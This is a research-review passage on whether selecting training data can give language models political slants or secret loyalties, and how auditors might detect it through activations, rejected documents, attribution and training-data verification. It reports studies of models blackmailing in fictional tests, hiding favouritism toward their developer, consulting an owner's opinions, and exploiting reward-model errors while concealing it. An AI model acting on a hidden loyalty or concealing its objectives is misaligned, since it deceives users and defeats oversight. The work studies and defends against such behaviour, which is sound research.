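A more direct approach is to compare a base model with its own post-trained version, since both went through the same pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

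They first trained a copy of the base model to reproduce the post-trained model's activations on ordinary user prompts. This removes general differences between the two models, such as the assistant's tendency to answer questions. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and measured where their activations still differed. A large difference suggests that the post-trained model processes those prompts in a special way that the copy could not have learned from ordinary ones.

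For Qwen, the group about politically sensitive topics in China showed the largest difference of all 518 groups, roughly four standard deviations above the average. When the researchers ran the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2, the Chinese topics were below average, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always produce this difference. For a DeepSeek model, the signal was much weaker, at 0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations depending on the measure.

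This is the best evidence here that post-training changed how a Chinese model handles these subjects. It does not show that the change was censorship, because the method measures internal differences and not the content of answers. An appendix to the paper states with high confidence that the behaviour was deliberate, but the paper's listed limitations include that the comparison cannot establish intent. The Qwen result comes from ten prompts in one group and a fairly small model.

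The comparison does not rule out political selection of the pretraining data either. If Alibaba had removed every article about a protest before pretraining, the base model and the assistant would both lack information about it, and their activations might match well. The method can detect what post-training added, but not what is missing from both versions. It would also miss a broad slant that affected answers to ordinary prompts, because the copied model would learn to reproduce that slant.

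Testing the base model would help to fill this gap. If it could complete a sentence about Liu Xiaobo correctly but the assistant called him a Japanese scientist, later training would almost certainly be the cause. If neither could identify him, omission from the training data would be a more likely cause, although a small model might also have failed to retain the information.

### From refusals to official accounts

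Refusal is only one form of censorship. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted both refusals and answers that advanced the government's account. Calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" would count as the latter. They tested nine open models that process both images and text, seven of them from China, in 21,708 trials. Two language models judged every answer, and their labels agreed with the majority of three human experts about 89 per cent of the time on a sample of 200.

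Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an official framing. For example, a model that used an official framing in 10 per cent of its English answers would use one in about 25 per cent of its Chinese answers. The effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China. Models from China also gave the official account more often than the others, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge.

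Language therefore mattered about as much as origin for framing, whereas Pan and Xu found that it mattered much less for refusals. This suggests that framing and refusals have partly different causes. A Chinese company has to decide to make its model refuse, but any model trained on Chinese web text may pick up official phrases from it, as Waight and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues treat origin as a stand-in for all the choices that developers don't disclose, so the difference between Chinese and other models could still come from selected data, later training or both.

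Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing became more common. The models also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters and the last one has a different architecture, so a change in censorship policy is only one possible explanation. But the trend would fit the Chinese standard, which calls for developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that they should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot comply by making the model refuse everything political. Alibaba could have taught its models acceptable answers in post-training or given them more official text in pretraining, and tests of the finished models cannot distinguish between the two.

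## When does a slanted selection amount to an implanted allegiance?

A model has an opinion if it defends a president's fuel subsidy because most of the coverage it trained on was favourable. It has a lean if it sides with the president's party on most subjects, including the subsidy. It has a loyalty if it defends the subsidy because the president supports it. These look alike until the president abolishes the subsidy. A model with only an opinion or a lean would probably go on defending it, but a loyal model would change sides once it had news of his decision.

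The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a similar distinction, with the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare. A model that values animal welfare for its own sake happens to advance his interests, but only a model that promotes it because he cares about it is loyal to him. A loyal model might put his interests above other people's, perform better or ignore restrictions when it believes he set the task, or rate him more highly than is justified, which is the hardest of these behaviors to distinguish from a lean.

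Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth ranges from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to the model continuously assessing its situation. Action breadth ranges from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal.

A slant that comes from selected text can usually appear whenever someone raises the subject, but it mainly changes what the model says. A double standard in favour of one party is already an allegiance, though a limited one. A model with a broad loyalty might also mark down a critic's job application or write weaker code for an opposition website.

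### What has selection alone produced?

Researchers have slanted models by selecting existing text to train them on. Llama 2 expressed favourable opinions after training on scripted Chinese news, and older models developed general political leans after training on partisan news and forums. The misinformation detectors built from those older models came close to applying a double standard.

*Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that data selection can change how a model chooses to act. Each test scenario offered two actions, such as building a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the model's own. Filtering discussion of AI out of the training data reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent on questions based on articles, and from 40 to 22 per cent on questions based on a textbook. But the scenarios were simple, and none tested loyalty to a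 particular person or party.

Selecting post-training data can also change a model's dispositions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* strengthened traits including sycophancy and misalignment by choosing rows of preference data. Sycophancy resembles loyalty, except that a sycophantic model favours whoever is talking to it.

No published experiment appears to have used selection alone to make a model act for a particular leader, party or state. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models that favour one politician, but the researchers made them by adding fine-tuning examples.

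### Could selected pretraining text make a model act for someone?

One reason to think so is that models seem to learn from stories how an AI is expected to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. They concluded that where safety training had gaps, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

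If stories affect behaviour in this way, a developer could keep stories where machines faithfully serve the state and drop those where they disobey it. Loyalty to one's creator is also common among people and fictional characters, so a corpus already contains many examples for a model to copy.

Earlier training text can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents that gave a different reason for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the pro-American explanation then endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and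 cultural questions. No one could have predicted this from the cheese conversations alone.

However, Kutasov's and Li's teams both added documents written for the purpose, while a developer who only selects data must find suitable text that already exists. Plenty of text praises political leaders, but probably very little shows an AI assistant quietly working for one.

Loyalty is also harder for a model to learn than praise. To serve a leader, a model has to infer what he wants now, which may differ from what he wanted when it was trained. If it puts his instructions above other people's, it also has to recognise which instructions are his. Training on favourable newspaper articles teaches it very little of this.

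Several experiments suggest that later training can weaken or erase values learned from documents:

- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model compassion towards animals. Training on documents gave it a score of 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers. That advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.
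- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One copy of a model trained on stories of well-behaved AI and another on stories of misbehaving AI, before both went through reasoning training. They differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, but not consistently in conversation. When the models worked as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable from those of a copy that had skipped the stories.

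In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed that a small amount of conflicting data can largely override a value a model was trained on. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter that puts fairness above profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

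Even then, the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model could likewise keep praising a leader without acting in his interests, so asking about its opinions would be a poor test of loyalty. Baines and colleagues also found that models followed rules less reliably when the training data described the rules without demonstrating them. This matters for data selection because political journalism describes leaders far more often than it shows an assistant serving one.

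These results are less reassuring about a developer who controls every stage of training. Unlike an outsider who slants a public dataset, such a developer can leave out fine-tuning examples that might undo the effect, and in the shipping experiment the earlier motive survived when nothing contradicted it. Selecting pretraining text could therefore prepare a model for loyalty, but on present evidence, a loyalty that guided the model's actions would probably also need demonstrations in post-training.

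### How can one tell curation from an implanted allegiance?

Whether a model has an allegiance is a separate question from whether somebody implanted it. Researchers can test for an allegiance by changing only who might benefit from the answer. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias on this question. In another test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so a preference can affect actions as well as answers.

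In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale where 1 means complete favouritism towards a model's own developer, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism.

The experiment could not show what caused the favouritism. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have intended it or caused it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or that the model might have developed it independently. An investigator would need evidence about how the developer chose the data before calling an allegiance implanted. Four questions can help with that judgement.

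Whether the developer intended to benefit the principal matters most, but outsiders can rarely establish this without internal messages or records of the alternatives the developer tested and rejected.

Whether the developer disclosed the rule determines whether an allegiance is open or secret, but a disclosed rule can still serve a principal, as the political rules in the Chinese standard do.

One test for an implanted allegiance is whether the developer can state the selection rule without naming who benefits. "Remove criticism of the president" fails this test, and "remove fabricated quotations" passes. The test can miss a deliberate slant, however. "Remove sites with few incoming links" also passes, but a developer might choose that rule because most opposition sites are small.

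An investigator can apply a swap test by asking whether the developer would keep the rule if it hurt the principal. This is the most useful of the four tests because it can expose a neutral-sounding rule that the developer chose for its effect. The investigator could also check whether the rule has ever hurt the principal and, if so, whether the developer kept it. The swap has to change who benefits but not what they did. If one party fabricates ten times as many quotations as another, a fair rule will remove ten times as many of its articles.

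It seems reasonable to call a slanted selection an implanted allegiance when the developer knew which principal the selection rule would favour, would have dropped the rule if it had favoured a rival, and produced a model that does favour that principal. If the developer also hid this, the allegiance is a secret loyalty.

### Four cases

A developer that excludes outlets under government sanctions may be obeying the law, as Tilde said it was. It passes the swap test if it would also exclude an outlet it liked once the government sanctioned it. But if the government fails the test, by sanctioning hostile broadcasters and sparing friendly ones that behave the same way, the developer carries the government's preference into the model, whether or not the developer shares it.

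A topic filter is harder to judge, because the developer chooses both the subjects and the text to filter. If a developer removes war coverage in one language because a government jails critics of the war, as Tilde did with Russian, it should do the same for the language of any allied country that jails such critics. Exempting the ally would count against the developer, unless it could show a relevant difference, such as a large independent press publishing in that language abroad.

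A developer that licenses only one side's newspapers may have bought from the only publisher willing to sell. The test is whether it offered the other side similar terms. If it paid a conservative newspaper group and turned down a cheaper offer from a liberal one of similar size and quality, that would suggest a political motive, though a poor archive or a legal dispute could also explain the choice. Outsiders would need to see the rejected offers as well as the signed contract.

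A quality classifier can favour a party by accident. Suppose it keeps 600 of 1,000 articles from newspapers that support Party A, but only 450 of 1,000 from those that support Party B. An investigator could swap the names of the parties and their politicians in every article and run the classifier again. If the numbers barely change, the classifier is responding to something other than the names, such as style or subject matter.

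That result would make a deliberate preference for Party A's name unlikely, but it would not entirely clear the developer. Once the developer knows about the difference, leaving it alone is also a choice. If the developer would have corrected a 150-article gap in favour of Party B but accepts one in favour of Party A, the accidental slant has become deliberate.

### Isn't every corpus political?

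One objection to these criteria is that no selection of text is neutral, so calling some selections partisan is arbitrary. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to accept the premise: a position midway between left and right is itself political, doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or predict all of a decision's consequences.

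The conclusion doesn't follow, because "neutrality" can mean different things. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Any large corpus will help some political views more than others. A developer can still avoid choosing a rule because it helps a favoured party, and the swap test checks for this. Fisher and colleagues themselves defend approximate neutrality, using the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

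The objection has more force against anyone who claims to have measured a corpus's slant. Suppose a president claims that his tariff created jobs, and 45 per cent of the articles in a corpus that discuss the claim support it. With invented figures, four plausible standards give four different verdicts:

| Standard | Support it would call for | How the corpus compares |
|---|---|---|
| The crawl as found | 70% | 25 points against the president |
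| Population opinion | 45% | Balanced |
| Expert consensus | 10% | 35 points in his favour |
| Equal space for each side | 50% | 5 points against him |

The crawl is the easiest standard to apply, but it reflects the effects of censorship and blocked crawlers. Population opinion seems more democratic, but using it requires choosing which country's population should count. Population opinion can also be a circular standard. If the president controls television and persuades most people that his tariff worked, a corpus that repeats the claim will look balanced by that standard.

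Expert consensus is the best standard for judging whether a tariff created jobs, but economists have no special authority over whether a country should accept higher prices to protect those jobs. Using this standard also gives influence to whoever decides who counts as an expert.

Equal space avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. It can also lead to false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". The US Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine was looser and, as Finke and Casper explain, required broadcasters to provide an opportunity for contrasting views.

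No single standard works for every subject. Expert consensus is appropriate for well-established facts, while a developer might reasonably use public opinion or a range of views for disputes about values. But the developer could choose whichever standard suits its side on each issue. For example, it might follow experts on vaccines and public opinion on immigration because both choices help the same party. Each choice may be defensible alone, but if the developer would reverse them if they hurt that party, it fails the swap test. Choosing the standards before measuring the corpus would make it harder to pick them for partisan advantage.

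### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In his blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) described asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

Other people got similar results. In a test reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok assessed the candidates in a mayoral election and noted that Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the phrase "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" from the model's reasoning.

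This looks more like loyalty than a lean does, because Grok was consulting Musk's stated views instead of relying only on opinions it had already learned. If Musk had changed his mind, its answer might have changed too. But the behaviour was limited and inconsistent. Grok did not mention Musk in most of its answers, and the known cases involved only searches and opinions. In one conversation, it answered the question about Israel and the Palestinians by searching for its own earlier statements, and chose "Palestine".

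xAI said the behaviour was unintended. By its account, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said and "align itself with the company".

Willison's tests support this explanation. The system prompt, the instructions xAI gives the model before each conversation, did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments and did not look up Musk's views. Users could also see the searches, which makes a secret loyalty less likely.

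Outsiders had little evidence for checking xAI's account. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the company had not released documents describing the model's training data. Musk had also said publicly that he wanted to change Grok's politics by changing its data. xAI responded by instructing the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the cause lay at least partly in training.

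If xAI's account is true, Grok 4 had a kind of accidental allegiance, not a secret loyalty, which requires intent. Ordinary facts about who owned xAI were enough for the model to treat Musk's views as relevant, so nobody needed to select text that praised him.

Researchers could test this explanation by telling the same model that another company had built it, then asking the same questions. If it looked up that company's owner, its allegiance would be to whoever it took to be its maker. If it still searched for Musk, that would point to something more specific in its training, although his fame and his many posts on X could also explain it.

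## How could an auditor detect a slant in the corpus as a whole?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model.

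Three of the teams had access to the model and its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. Only about 450 of those sequences (0.01 per cent) came from the invented documents, but all three teams found them. One researcher took 90 minutes, using a tool that identifies concepts in a model's internal activity and shows the training text that activates each one. A team that was not allowed to use this tool found the documents with keyword searches after ten researcher-hours. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

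The researchers later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have worked too. When they searched for "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", an invented document was the 20th result.

In each of these searches, the corpus contained the evidence. If a developer has only removed articles critical of a leader, no search of the corpus can return them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's objective may never be stated in its training data, and that some of their techniques may work less well when behaviour comes from more diffuse influences.

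The rules of the game also barred the teams from comparing the training data with Anthropic's real corpora, because auditors would not usually have an unmodified version. But an auditor needs something to compare the data with in order to detect selection.

### What to compare

Five comparisons could reveal a slant, and each requires different access:

| Comparison | What the auditor needs | What could mislead the auditor |
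|---|---|---|
| Kept and rejected documents | The rejected documents | Differences in topic or quality |
| The corpus and independent crawls | The corpus and a public crawl from the same period | Sites that block some crawlers; licensed text |
| Coverage of rival parties or similar states | The corpus, with the stance of each document labelled | Real differences in how the rivals behaved |
| Successive versions of the filter | Code, blocklists, classifiers and their change history | Decisions that nobody recorded |
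| Mixture weights and the stated reason for them | The full training recipe and the scores behind it | Several mixtures that fit the reason equally well |

The most direct comparison is between kept and rejected documents, because it measures what the developer's filter did. The auditor doesn't have to decide how favourable coverage of a leader should be.

### A worked example with rejected documents

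A candidate pool might contain 10,000 documents about a leader, 6,000 critical and 4,000 favourable. If the filter removes 2,400 of the critical documents (40 per cent) and 800 of the favourable ones (20 per cent), the favourable share rises from 40 per cent in the pool to 47 per cent in the corpus (3,200 of 6,800).

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points with this many documents, but the type of document might. Here the pool contains both news articles and forum posts, and most of the forum posts are critical. The same totals could come from two very different filters:

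| | Critical documents removed | Favourable documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| **All documents** | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 800 of 4,000 (20%) |
| **Filter A:** news articles | 240 of 2,400 (10%) | 320 of 3,200 (10%) |
| **Filter A:** forum posts | 2,160 of 3,600 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| **Filter B:** news articles | 960 of 2,400 (40%) | 640 of 3,200 (20%) |
| **Filter B:** forum posts | 1,440 of 3,600 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

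Filter A removes far more forum posts than news articles, but within each type it removes critical and favourable documents at the same rate. The leader benefits only because his critics mostly write on forums. Filter B removes critical documents at twice the rate of favourable ones among both forum posts and news articles, so document type explains none of the gap.

Topic can have the same effect as document type. If critical articles more often describe violence, a filter against violent content will remove more of them. The auditor should therefore compare documents that are similar in type, topic, length and quality.

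However, the auditor should not measure quality with the developer's own classifier. If that classifier gives low scores to criticism of the leader, and the filter removes everything with a low score, critical and favourable documents with the same score will have the same removal rate. The comparison will then hide the gap that the classifier caused. Human raters who judge the writing with the leader's name hidden would provide a better measure.

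This comparison is also fairly robust to labelling mistakes. If the auditor mislabels one document in ten in each direction, the measured removal rates become 38.6 and 22.9 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Mistakes would distort the comparison more if they were more common among rejected documents than among kept ones.

Even Filter A does not completely clear the developer, because the rejected documents show what a filter did but not why the developer chose it.

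### Rivals, crawls and code

An auditor can repeat the exercise for the leader's main rival to check whether the filter removes criticism in general or favours the leader. In the example, the filter keeps 80 per cent of the favourable documents about the leader and 60 per cent of the critical ones. If it keeps the same percentages for the rival, it probably removes angry or negative writing in general. If it keeps 70 per cent of both kinds for the rival, it favours the leader in particular. A filter that removes criticism of everyone still helps whoever is criticised most, which is often the government.

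An auditor who has the corpus but not the rejected documents can compare the corpus with a public crawl such as Common Crawl. Censorship and blocking also affect public crawls, so their balance of opinion is not a neutral standard. Comparing the coverage of a leader with that of his rival reduces this problem. Suppose the favourable share of the leader's coverage is 45 per cent in the public crawl and 58 per cent in the corpus, while his rival's is 50 per cent in the crawl and 49 per cent in the corpus. A general preference for calm prose should have moved both figures in the same direction, so the 13-point rise for the leader alone needs another explanation. One possibility is that the newspapers most critical of him blocked the developer's crawler but not Common Crawl's, which the auditor can check in their robots.txt files.

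To check for a slant toward a state, the auditor could compare coverage of similar events, such as disputed elections in two neighbouring countries with equally free presses. The match will never be perfect, because one election may really have been more dishonest than the other.

An auditor can use the filter's change history to find out when a slant appeared. They can run every past version of the filter on the same 10,000 documents and record the favourable share of the documents each version keeps. If that share is about 41 per cent for the first 14 versions and 55 per cent from the fifteenth onwards, the auditor can look at what changed between the fourteenth and fifteenth versions, who changed it and what reason they gave. This takes little compute because it does not involve training a language model. If the filter relies on a classifier, the auditor also needs each version of the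 classifier and its training examples, because the filter's code contains only a call to the classifier.

An auditor can check mixture weights most easily when the developer has given a reason for them. If the developer says it included a state news agency's stories three times because the agency had high quality scores, it should have repeated other outlets with the same scores about as often. If it says an automated search chose the weights, the auditor can rerun the search. If training on the agency's stories once gives about the same test scores as training on them three times, test scores don't explain the choice. Similarly, a developer that saved the agency's text for the end of training should have done the same with similar text.

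### Training small models with and without the filter

These comparisons measure the corpus, but a slant in the corpus matters only if it changes the model. The most direct test is to train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. For a political filter, the auditor should also train a third model on a corpus that is missing the same number of documents about the leader, chosen at random. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a change in the model came from removing criticism of him or from removing text about him in general.

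The auditor could then give each model the start of a neutral sentence about the leader and compare the probabilities of favourable and critical endings. This should work better than a political questionnaire, which small base models often answer inconsistently. Two models trained on identical data differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to train each model several times.

Training these models takes little computation compared with training a commercial model. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1/2,000 of the computation of a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's pretraining run. Nine of the smaller models, three for each version of the corpus, would together need less than half a per cent of the larger model's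 computation.

If the small models differ in the expected direction, that is good evidence that the filter matters. But because of the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, a larger model might absorb the slant even when the small ones show no such difference. Repeating the test at full size would settle this, but Tilde, for one, could not afford it.

### Tracing behaviour to groups of documents

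Data attribution tries to estimate the effect of removing documents without training a new model. The classic tool, the influence function, calculates how the trained model's output would change if one document counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing that document entirely. To estimate the effect of removing a whole newspaper, the auditor adds up the influences of its articles.

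This extrapolation could go badly wrong for large groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested it on five datasets by removing groups that made up between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. They chose groups whose members had something in common, because the effects of removing these should be the hardest to predict. The predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. An auditor could thus rank newspapers by influence fairly well without knowing how much each one had shifted the model. However, Koh and colleagues tested only logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, and they showed that the strong correlation need not hold in general.

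One reason for the errors is that similar documents overlap. If 300 outlets print the same government script, removing one copy changes almost nothing, but removing all 300 could change a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of documents, based on how similarly the two affect the output. The corrected estimates matched the results of retraining much better than simple sums did, but the researchers checked this only on small models, the largest an image classifier. Another version of the method covers adding documents from a pool, so an auditor with access to the rejected articles could in principle estimate the effect of restoring them.

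Older attribution methods often fail on large neural networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate each training example's influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and predicted how its losses on test questions would change after they removed a random 1 per cent of the training examples. Their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the actual changes, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent. The effect of a political filter could be harder to predict than that of these random removals, because the documents it drops have much in common.

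For each output it explains, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining the answers to 200 questions about a leader separately would take as much computation as 600 to 1,000 training runs. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single backward pass can explain any weighted combination of outputs, so an auditor would need only one pass to explain the average lean across all 200 questions. They also developed ways to approximate the separate results from a limited number of passes, and tested them on a language model with 92 million parameters. Even a single pass would be far too expensive for the pretraining of a leading commercial model.

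Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a model's output and work back to the training texts that influenced it. They adjust a finished model to make one of its outputs more likely, then less likely, and measure which training texts it now predicts better or worse. Their method can trace style as well as facts, and works on units of text of any size. An auditor might use it to check whether a flattering answer about a leader owes more to one news agency than to the rest of the press.

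### Can an auditor predict a slant before training?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how training on a dataset would change a model without doing the training. They ran the dataset through the model, averaged the model's internal activity over all the examples, and added a multiple of this average to its activity while it answered test questions. If training on the dataset would push the model towards a preference, the altered model's answers might already show it.

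They tested this on fine-tuning datasets that looked harmless but gave models a preference for an animal, a place or a politician. People and language models had screened the examples to make sure that they seemed unrelated to the target. A keyword search and a language model acting as judge detected nothing. For the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3, the new method gave these results:

| Target | Chosen before training | Predicted | Chosen after training |
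|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the only politician among the four, it predicted the right direction but only a small fraction of the effect. It predicted the wrong direction for New York City.

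The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and for Reagan it found the right direction from only four examples. But the results depend heavily on how large a multiple of the average the researchers add. They tried a range of values and reported the best result, and an auditor who doesn't already know the answer may find it difficult to choose the right value. Their datasets also contained only biased examples, and they left mixtures of biased and ordinary text for later work. A slanted corpus is such a mixture, so the method can provide an early warning at best.

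Another approach, used in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, is to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words. The method first searches for a set of numbers that, when placed where a model's written instructions would normally go, makes the model predict the dataset as well as possible. It then has the model express these numbers as text and keeps the wording that best fits the data. In tests on number sequences from models told to love an animal, the paper reports that the recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

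The method also worked on data that the researchers had only selected. They chose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of answers to make models sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced text from which an AI auditor could often identify the trait. Random selections from the same data almost never produced such text, so a false alarm seems unlikely.

This is the most promising evidence that an auditor could detect selection without seeing the rejected data. The untrained model in effect serves as the baseline in place of the missing pool, which would be a problem if it already had the slant the auditor was looking for. The recovered text can also contain invented details (one description of sycophancy included an unrelated complaint about carbohydrates). A single description may capture only a dataset's most obvious effects, so it could miss a tilt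 towards one leader, which would be a very small part of what there is to describe in a large pretraining corpus.

### Auditing without the data

With access only to the finished model, an auditor can test what it has memorised, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media. If the model can't complete a passage, that is weak evidence that the passage was missing from its training data, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that many tests for whether a model trained on a particular text do little better than guessing once the developer has removed duplicates from the data.

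Comparing two sources is more informative than testing one. If a model can complete passages from 40 of 1,000 articles in a government newspaper but only 2 of 1,000 in an opposition newspaper, the developer may have dropped the opposition paper or given it a low weight. Alternatively, other websites might have copied the government paper more often, which makes its text easier to memorise. An auditor can reduce the effect of copying by choosing articles with similar numbers of copies in a public crawl, but would still not know whether the opposition paper had blocked the developer's crawler.

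Hayase and colleagues get their information from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish it even when they keep the model private, so that customers can estimate costs. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This method finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the pair into one token, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most frequent.

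For example, suppose a sample contains English and computer code. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 100 times per page of English and 10 times per page of code. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 5 times per page of English and 60 times per page of code. If the program merged "t" and "h" first, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the whole sample as the semicolon and line break. If *e* is the share of English, then 100*e* + 10(1 − *e*) ≥ 5*e* + 60(1 − *e*), so English made up at least 34.5 per cent of the sample. Every later merge adds more limits, and the researchers solve for the mixture that fits them best.

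The method was tested on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of text. Its estimates of each share were typically off by only about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, and by about 1.3 points for mixtures of five types of source, such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. By the same method, an estimated 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's.

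This method could show that a developer used hardly any text in a minority language, but it is almost useless for measuring opinions, because two newspapers that disagree about a leader use nearly the same words. The auditor also needs sample text from every category, and a developer may build its tokenizer from different text than it uses to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, the method indicated that 23 per cent of the tokenizer's text came from books, while Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's training text.

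### Did the developer use the corpus it declared?

A developer might show an auditor with full access a balanced corpus but train the model on a slanted one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check in which the developer hands over its training data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

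The developer must also derive the model's random starting point and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. This requirement makes it extremely hard to invent a different dataset later that fits the same checkpoints.

A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor then samples the declared text for each stretch of training and checks whether the model's predictions of it improved at the right checkpoint. If a result looks wrong, the auditor can repeat that stretch of training and compare the results. Testing 1 per cent of the text takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, not counting any repeated stretches.

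In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the text declared for one stretch of training. Undeclared text is harder to detect because the auditor cannot test the model on it. Repeating the right stretch of training would reveal even small additions, but an auditor could miss a modest amount of extra text in a few places. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

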